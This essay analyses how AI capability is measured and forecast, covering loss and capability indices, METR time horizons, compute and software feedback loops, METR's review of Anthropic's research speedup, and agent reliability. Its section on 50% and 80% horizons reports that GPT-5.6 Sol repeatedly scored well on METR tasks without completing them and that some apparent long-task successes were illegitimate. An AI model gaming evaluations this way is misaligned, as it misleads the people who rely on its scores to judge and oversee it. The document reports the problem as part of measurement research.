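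The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is much larger than added training compute would usually produce in the eleven months between their releases. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart on Epoch AI's index and 1.05 units apart on the scale in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, so 22 points is a little under one unit. At the slope Ho and colleagues estimated from Llama models, a gain of that size would take about 300 times as much training compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year.

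The rest of the gain must have come from something other than the size of the run. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of it. Because o1 and o3 also reason at length, these scores alone don't show how much came from that training and how much from the added inference compute. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on the RL stage, because it measures only the base model.

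GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4o, had a lower loss and scored ten points higher. Among models that didn't reason at length, more compute, lower loss and higher capability still went together. But GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3, which had a higher loss. If developers had agreed only to limit how low a model's loss could go, GPT-4.5 would have reached the limit before o3, the more capable model.

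OpenAI released GPT-5.5 fourteen months after GPT-4.5. The two models had about the same loss, but Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 at 159 points and GPT-4.5 at 138.

Pachocki's view of training could reconcile these results. He describes pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and RL as ways to draw them out. On that view, GPT-4o's base model already contained much of what o3 could later do, and loss measures a model's potential while the index measures how much of that potential developers have drawn out. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* partly supports this, since models with lower loss did better after equal amounts of RL.

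However, the distinction is hard to test because nobody can observe a model's undeveloped potential directly, and a later training method may always draw out more. A developer who wants to know what a model can do now still has to test it after RL. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which is a narrower claim than Pachocki's.

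### Faster gains in capability since 2024

Capability began improving faster well before OpenAI's loss did. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The best score among models that didn't reason at length had been rising by 6 points a year. When the first reasoning models appeared, their trend line was also nearly 5 points above the line for the others, or about nine months of progress at the older rate.

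A trend line with a break in it will almost always fit past data better than a single straight line, so a good fit is weak evidence of a real change. Epoch AI therefore tested how well eight kinds of curve predict new data. It fitted each one to results up to a certain date, measured its error over the following six months, and repeated the test with later dates. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the speedup itself is more certain than its size or form.

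The time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, shows a similar change. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For models released since 2024, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year, and METR's November 2026 update gives 3.6 months. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the time horizon at 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5, a 45-fold increase over a period in which loss hardly changed.

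The speedup is hard to attribute to one cause because, within a few months, developers increased inference compute, used more RL, and trained models to write out their reasoning. Its timing also doesn't exactly match the release of the first reasoning models. Epoch AI dates the speedup in the ECI to April 2024, five months before those models, and a 40% speedup in time horizons to October 2024. A commenter in the online discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggested that RL on tasks with checkable answers was already helping before models wrote long chains of reasoning, since Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet kept up with o1 on software engineering tasks. The suggestion fits Anthropic's figures, in which the two Sonnet models had almost the same loss, but it is still a guess about how Anthropic trained them.

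The gains may also be narrower than the indices suggest. Epoch AI notes that the measures that sped up are mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and RL therefore works best. The ECI and the time horizon both draw heavily on the kinds of task that developers train for, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the time horizon with OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. The length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Real work has less definite goals than a benchmark, so progress on benchmarks may overstate progress in use.

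### Why the capability indices did not speed up in 2026

Loss has fallen rapidly since February 2026, but OpenAI's models have not improved faster on the capability indices, as they should have if lower loss reliably produced higher capability. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out eleven weeks apart, and their loss differed by roughly 0.06, twice the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's score rose by only 2.4 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, slightly less than the trend of 14 points a year would give, whereas it rose by about 9 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

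METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation on December 5, which Techkoll summarizes. Loss measures how well a model predicts each token but not how well it uses many output tokens to solve a problem, so progress in the second ability can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat. The balance between these two abilities has varied across OpenAI's models. The ECI and METR's own capability index don't limit how much models write, so both reflect the two abilities together.

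A slowdown in gains from long reasoning could hide faster progress in pretraining. Suppose that in 2025 better pretraining added 2 points to a company's score and better use of long reasoning added 12. In 2026, pretraining adds 10 and long reasoning adds 4. The score rises by 14 points in both years, so a chart of it would not show that the gain from pretraining had grown fivefold.

This explanation requires gains from long reasoning to have slowed at about the time gains from pretraining sped up. That could have happened because pretraining and RL compete for the same chips, and because a developer with a new base model may not yet have given it as much RL as the old one received. The METR researchers call their explanation a possibility, and their note had less review than METR's reports. Researchers could test it by making models answer without any intermediate steps. If the explanation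 is right, scores under that restriction should have risen unusually fast in 2026.

The indices might also miss the gains. A benchmark stops being informative once models answer almost everything correctly, as happened with MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, but about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so Understanding AI puts the highest legitimate score at around 93%. An index built from many benchmarks is less prone to this problem, but it still needs questions hard enough to tell the best models apart.

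Whether capability sped up again in 2026 also depends partly on whether one counts unreleased models. Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, include only released models, and no model released between mid-June and mid-August beat the record Claude Fable 5 set on June 9. By mid-August, the record was about 2 points below the trend, though still within the range Epoch AI considered likely. METR's study of Anthropic, which also covered unreleased models, found that progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025 (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

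### Small training runs and large budgets

Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to a model's capability. Most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of these models advanced the frontier and that some took far fewer operations, IT之家 reports.

Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with much less compute than the earlier trend would suggest. The *Rosetta Stone* paper compared models trained with similar amounts of compute, including some that had used around 4 × 10²⁶ operations by 2025, according to outside estimates. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, leading models in 2026 would have used about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, at least twenty times as much as most of that year's Claude models. Every 2026 Claude model on Epoch AI's list outscored Grok 4, which xAI had trained with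 about five times as much compute as GPT-5.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years. The Llama slope implies a 12-fold yearly software gain since April 2024. If compute did not grow over that period, the implied gain would be about 60-fold a year. Some of that gain probably comes from better software, and some probably appears only because the slope no longer applies.

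Anthropic's figures may not describe other companies. McCandlish said that Anthropic can't see how much compute its competitors use for training but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, other developers need larger runs to reach the same capability, and a forecaster who knew only the compute used in each run would rank these companies' models wrongly.

One run also uses only a small part of the compute these companies buy. A processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at 50% utilization would do about 6 × 10²² operations over a four-year working life. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the lifetime output of about 1,600 such processors, which would cost about $54 million at the H100's price of $34,000. Even if buildings, networks and power tripled that cost, it would be less than 2% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of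 2026.

The rest goes to serving users, running experiments, generating training data, and training models that the company never releases. Much of this could improve later models without counting toward any one model's training compute. For example, a method that halves the compute for a run may come out of hundreds of smaller runs that tested other ideas. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and McCandlish calls it an important foundation. Both statements can be true even if training runs are small, because a company can spend a growing budget on research while keeping each run the same size.

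Training compute for a single run has therefore become a poor guide to capability, but total compute may still be a good one. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute has grown roughly ninetyfold since 2023, while its models have improved very quickly. This doesn't show that the spending caused the improvement, because better models also attract more customers, who pay for more chips and use more of them. Anthropic hasn't published how it divides its compute between customers and research.

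## Whether finding better algorithms takes more hardware

Leading AI companies use most of their research compute on models they never release. Cunningham and colleagues report a 2025 estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments, meaning any training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product. Other researchers have estimated similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

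Developers find better training methods through these experiments. Analysts count the resulting gains as software progress, but finding better methods may take more chips every year. If it does, a halt in hardware growth would slow software progress too, even at a company that never wanted to train a larger model.

### Research as a production function

Economists use a production function, a formula that gives the output for any quantity of each input. In AI research, the output is better algorithms, and the inputs are effort and experiment compute. Effort covers the ideas, code and judgment that people and, increasingly, AI models contribute. A researcher may think of a new rule for adjusting weights and write the code for it, but she needs chips to train several models and see whether it helps, and the chips are useful only if she has an idea worth testing.

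The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers. A company that wants the most research for its money will then raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. A simple production function that gives the two inputs equal weight is

R = [½ × L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where R is research output, L is effort and E is experiment compute. Let both inputs start at 1, so that R is also 1. If effort then grows while compute stays fixed, research output rises to these levels.

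| σ | Tenfold effort | Thousandfold effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 500 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 (each needs the other) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When σ is 1 or more, extra effort can raise output without limit, even on the same chips. Below 1, output has a ceiling. At 0.5, the ceiling is twice the original output, and a tenfold increase in effort achieves most of that gain. At 0, extra researchers add no output because they have to wait for chips. Since companies may soon be able to add effort by running more copies of a model, a forecast of software progress on fixed hardware depends heavily on the value of σ.

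### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies, based on how the companies changed their mix of researchers and compute as the relative price of the two changed. In their baseline version, compute and labor are strong substitutes, so automated researchers could keep progress accelerating without much more hardware. In another version, which accounts for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments at the scale of leading models, σ is about 0.

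An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, and a company responds by using four times as much compute per researcher. Then σ is log 4 / log 2, or 2. Now suppose that a useful experiment also takes four times as much compute as before, because researchers have to test their ideas close to the scale of the leading models. Each researcher still runs the same number of experiments, although each experiment now costs twice as much (four times the compute at half the price). Calculated from experiments instead of compute, σ is 0.

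The disagreement is mostly about whether small experiments are informative. Some clearly are, such as the contest runs that produced Muon. But some methods help only at large scale, and small runs can make the wrong reinforcement learning recipe look best. The true σ may therefore differ from one kind of research to another, and a company short of compute would shift toward ideas it can test with less compute.

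Whitfill and Wu warn that their measures of research compute and wages rest on limited data, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If research compute grew at that rate while training runs grew fivefold a year, the number of full-size experiments a company could run would fall by about a third every year. But at a company like Anthropic, whose training runs mostly stayed under 10²⁶ operations in 2026, that number would probably have risen.

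### Time horizons if compute slows down

Whitfill and colleagues worked out in November 2025 what a strong dependence on compute would mean for the time horizon. They made the time horizon depend on training compute and algorithms, and they made algorithmic progress depend on investment in compute. In simplified form, with all growth rates on a log scale:

horizon growth = a × compute growth + b × algorithm growth

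algorithm growth = c × compute growth

Substituting the second line into the first gives

horizon growth = (a + b × c) × compute growth

The time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon, because algorithmic progress also slows when compute growth slows.

By METR's original estimate, the time horizon grew about 3.3-fold a year while training compute grew about fivefold. The sum in brackets is then ln 3.3 / ln 5, or about 0.74. If compute growth fell to 1.3-fold a year, the rate at which computation per dollar grows, the horizon would grow only about 1.2-fold a year, doubling every three and a half years instead of every seven months.

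Whitfill and colleagues applied the full model to OpenAI's own projection of its compute and found that models would complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had expected compute limits to matter less in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the measure. They extrapolated from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At one doubling every 218 days, models would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in eight doublings, or about 4.8 years. They expected limits on compute to slow this growth somewhat, and companies to make up part of the loss by investing more in algorithms. In the later model, companies can't make up the loss that way, because a lack of compute also slows the search for algorithms.

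Whitfill and colleagues assume, more than they show, that finding better algorithms takes more hardware. As they acknowledge, this assumption rules out a future in which software keeps accelerating by itself. Their main evidence is that compute and the time horizon both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, which can't show whether the algorithms depended on the compute. Their supporting experiments are limited.

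Since 2024, the time horizon has doubled about twice as often as before, while the largest training runs do not seem to have grown any faster. This counts against the simplest reading of the proportional rule. The rule could still hold if it applies to all the compute a company uses, including for experiments, and if that total has started growing much faster. Public figures on chip production and company spending give little sign of this, though companies don't publish how much compute they use for research.

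### The software feedback loop

Those who disagree point out that a better algorithm also reduces the compute that research needs. If a company can train and run its models with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, which then look for the next improvement. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this loop in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought on whether automated AI research would cause a "software intelligence explosion".

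Better ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances, and the loop has to overcome this. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R research effort. A common way to write the relationship is

growth rate of A = constant × R / A^(1/r)

Here r is the return to research, or how many times A doubles for each doubling of R. Dividing by a power of A means that the same effort yields a smaller percentage gain as the algorithms improve. Suppose that AI models do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that R doubles whenever A does, and that the first doubling takes a year. If r is 1.25, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the tenth takes about three and a half months. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer, and the tenth takes nearly five years. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes a year.

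Two other conditions matter as much as r. AI has to be able to do the whole job, and extra effort has to raise research output without extra experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives reasons to expect an enormous increase in effort. World research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the paper estimates that the total cognitive labor of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. If human labor grows 4% a year, 500 times that rate is 2,000%, a 21-fold increase every year. AI labor worth 1% of the human total would be worth 21% of that total a year later and more than four times the human total a year after that.

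Part of that growth comes from hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply a 4.5-fold yearly increase in training compute by a threefold gain from better training algorithms and another threefold gain from later improvements, such as better prompting and tools. Without new chips, only the last two would remain, and developers achieved both while their compute was growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect less dramatic progress in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. They put computer science among the faster fields, but AI research is a branch of computer science with very expensive experiments, so their argument still depends on σ.

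AI systems that do research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. With a fixed amount of hardware, adding more AI researchers would eventually leave less compute for testing their ideas.

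### How strong the loop has been

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates without any added inputs if the product is greater than 1:

return to research × research effort per capability point × capability points per unit of effective compute

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Both have grown about threefold a year, so the return is 1. The last number is 6.5, the ECI points a model gains when the natural logarithm of its compute rises by one. The loop is then self-sustaining if one more ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

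Self-reports from Anthropic staff suggest a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. If that whole gain came from the 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is very likely an overestimate, so the effect of each point is probably smaller.

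The 6.5 is probably too high because it comes from fitting one line to all models. The slope that Ho and colleagues measured within generations of Llama models converts to about 3.8 points, which alone would raise the threshold to 26%. But with the lower slope, software must have improved faster, about sixfold a year, and the return to research rises to about 1.6. The two corrections nearly cancel, leaving a threshold of about 16%, so the comparison with 9% holds up fairly well, at least on past averages.

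The average may no longer apply. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to increase as models improve, and there are signs of this. When Anthropic compared Claude with its human researchers at making AI research decisions, Claude models from 2025 did better half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. AI models also beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimization problems, though the models still do badly at complex debugging.

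Uneven abilities like these could produce a burst of progress that then stops. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute from 2 units to 1.1, a 1.8-fold gain. Even making it infinitely efficient gives only a twofold gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that a computer can easily check, such as speeding up existing code, and less with designing new kinds of networks.

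Their paper also describes a slower loop in which better models earn more revenue, revenue buys more chips, and more chips produce better models. Progress could accelerate this way even if σ were 0, but it would depend on hardware throughout.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

The best evidence on how strong the loop currently is comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

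The main public evidence is the growth of scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and that METR got a higher number because it included newer unreleased models. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analyzing the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 with models from other companies included.

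METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the added speed, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without the added AI assistance.

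Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but defended the redactions, arguing that explaining exactly what drove the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. METR said that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than it considered ideal, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both quite unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

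The estimate may be too high, because benchmarks may overstate progress on ordinary work and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration, so they are less likely to have read the data wishfully. The estimate could also soon understate the speed of progress, because Anthropic may automate more of its research.

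Staff gave much larger figures for their own work. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

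### How much of the work Claude does

By Anthropic's own measure from September 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work. People told METR that the speedup still came mainly from AI assistance rather than from work AI did on its own, though they saw signs that this would change soon. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year.

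Partial automation can only go so far if each research task needs the others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for the limit. When AI does a share α of the tasks and people do the rest, research capacity can never exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

even if AI labor is unlimited. Here L is the capacity of the human researchers alone, and σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. If σ is 0.5, automating 26% of tasks allows at most a 1.8-fold increase in capacity. Automating 50% allows fourfold, and 90% allows a hundredfold. Leading a project is not the same as doing every task in it, and AI also speeds up the tasks that people still do, so the 1.8 is only a rough comparison with METR's twofold estimate. But the limit rises much more steeply as the last tasks go, which means that a steady increase in automation could bring modest speedups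 for some time and then very large ones. The formula covers only the shortage of people. Even full automation would not remove a shortage of experiment compute.

### What the speedup suggests about σ

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for testing their ideas, and that compute should get part of the credit. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

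software progress = constant × labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, and σ is 1. With compute fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much effective labor. If Anthropic also had 2.2 times as much research compute as its old trend would have given it, compute would account for half of the doubling on a log scale, and effective labor would have to rise only about 1.9-fold. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below 50%.

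This is a good objection to the 80% figure, but it relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do. METR saw the company's compute records, but the public hasn't and so can't tell how much extra research compute there was. METR did rule out the size of the training runs as a cause, but that doesn't settle the question, because most research compute goes to experiments.

METR's results favor a model in which more effort speeds up progress but compute still matters. They fit poorly with a rule that ties progress to the size of training runs. They also make a σ of 0 unlikely, unless growth in Anthropic's experiment compute sped up as much as its progress did. In that case, the extra chips would have determined the rate of progress, not the AI assistance.

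These findings don't show whether σ is above or below 1, which determines what would happen if hardware stopped growing. In the equal-weight formula with compute fixed, a fourfold increase in effort doubles research output if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, the 12-fold increase that staff reported raises output 1.85-fold. Both results are close to what METR found. Another tenfold increase in effort would then raise output to 6.3 times its original level if σ is 1, but only to 1.98 times if σ is 0.5, because Anthropic would already be near its ceiling.

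METR looked for signs of such a ceiling and found no convincing evidence that experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithms would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. That makes the lower value of σ less plausible. However, METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study and said it might have missed some. Anthropic's compute was also growing throughout, so the finding applies to a company that keeps getting more chips. It gives much less support to the claim that automated research could keep improving software with a fixed stock of chips.

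Companies could measure σ directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, then comparing how much they achieve. They suggest using AI labor in place of people to reduce the cost. A company could spend even less by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

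## Whether more capable models are more dependable

A company can hand work over to AI models only if they do it correctly, every time, and as the company asked. Most people mean much the same thing by good software. Capability indices measure only the average share of tasks a model completes. That average can rise quickly while the model still fails too often, or too badly, to be left unsupervised.

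### How small error rates add up

An agent that works for hours takes many steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. If the agent gets each step right with probability p and its mistakes are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
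|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting an agent's error rate tenfold lets it take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. If users then give it tasks that long, it will fail as often as before.

Agents can correct some of their mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises its chance of completing a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. Much of the growth in time horizons seems to come from gains of this kind. Real mistakes are also not independent, and can cluster in a few tasks. A model that misreads one task in 100, gets every step of it wrong, and makes no other mistakes still has a 1% error rate per step, but it completes 99% of its tasks.

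Some failures are so rare that ordinary testing misses them. Suppose a model gives out dangerous information once in a million requests. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly find nothing, while a billion requests from users would produce about 1,000 cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed estimating how likely each test request is to produce the unwanted behavior, even if it never occurs during the test, and using the largest of these probabilities to forecast failures over far more requests. A better model doesn't necessarily cause fewer such failures. If its failure rate is a tenth as high but people use it a hundred times as much, it will fail ten times as often.

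### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizons show how task length and success rate trade off. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to its results on tasks that take human experts different amounts of time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. The curve has roughly the form

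success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^s)

where t is the length of the task, H the 50% horizon and s the steepness of the curve.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated in May 2026 that the best public models succeed 50% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about 1.5 hours. Those two figures imply a steepness of about 0.67 for the curve relating success rate to task length, which gives the following task lengths for other success rates.

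| Required success rate | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 44 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and the 44-second figure is probably much too pessimistic because the fitted curve is sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that this sensitivity tends to make the curve too shallow, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. Part of the gap between the two horizons therefore comes from the choice of curve. The data are also limited, with about 230 tasks ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. METR's range for the 12-hour estimate was 5 to 61 hours.

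METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the gap between them is widening in hours but not as a ratio. For the models that Metavert lists, the 80% horizon has been four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. A ratio of eight is three doublings, so if horizons double every 3.6 months, models reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about 11 months after they reach 50%. On the same curve, they would reach 99% about ten doublings, or three years, after 50%. By this measure, more capable models are more dependable, but the delay in reaching the required success rate is longer for jobs that tolerate fewer failures.

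These estimates assume that runs scored as successes really were successes. When METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. *The perilous state of frontier AI* recounts that METR tried and failed to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model repeatedly found ways to score well without completing the tasks, so the estimate ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, and METR dismissed it as meaningless. A more capable model is likely to find more of these shortcuts, so its score is a less reliable sign that it did the job.

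### Success rates on real work

OpenAI has begun to publish how often agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. According to *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are large gains, but agents still failed more than half of the time on both sets of tasks.

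Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. In broader categories, they succeeded on 69% of communication tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. TechRadar also reports that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct.

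According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The success rate could rise without any change in the model if researchers learn which tasks agents fail at and stop delegating them, or fall if they trust a new model with harder tasks.

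Naam calculates that agents meet a higher standard, 80% success, only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% success on tasks of four hours in early 2026, 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's.

Much of that gap may come from how each side measures task length. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the field might be as much as ten times faster. At that speed, a company's own expert could finish a task that METR counts as four hours in 24 minutes. That would explain most of the 15-fold gap, though OpenAI's October models should also have been better than a model from early in the year. The rest probably comes from the messiness of real work.

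The weakness is clearest in work that is hard to check. For METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on coding and on tasks that require judgment. In one judgment task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to work that nobody can score quickly.

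A model can be extremely useful and still show poor judgment. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which teams worked on difficult scientific problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. In one exercise 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But Anthropic also described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" like those of earlier models. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. A non-expert would find these mistakes harder to notice than a program crash.

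### What reliability tests of agents have found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to measure dependability separately from average success. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web and handles files. In the other, τ-bench, an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for airline customers. Nearly half of its 50 airline tasks contained errors, so the researchers kept only the 26 that others had verified.

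The researchers ran each task five times to measure consistency. To measure robustness, they reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. They asked each agent how confident it was in its work and compared the answers with the results. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They reported safety separately, because averaging could hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%.

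Accuracy improved much faster than reliability over those two years. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's customer service tasks have a more regular structure, which may make consistent behavior easier. Agents failed less often in 2026 than in 2024, but the reliability score is separate from average success, and a small rise in it means that the remaining failures were about as hard to anticipate as before.

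Consistency was low for every model. An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. The first figure matters to a researcher who can pick the best attempt, and the second to an airline whose customers all expect the same answer. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely, which makes costs hard to plan.

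Most models handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but many were sensitive to how a request was worded. For example, an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" may fail on "end my plan". The researchers found this counterintuitive because a tool failure seems harder to handle than a change in wording.

Models' confidence now matches their success rates more closely, but it has not become a reliably better guide to which tasks they got right. A model that completes 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. To be useful for that, confidence has to be higher on the tasks the model gets right. Models have generally improved at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than their predecessors.

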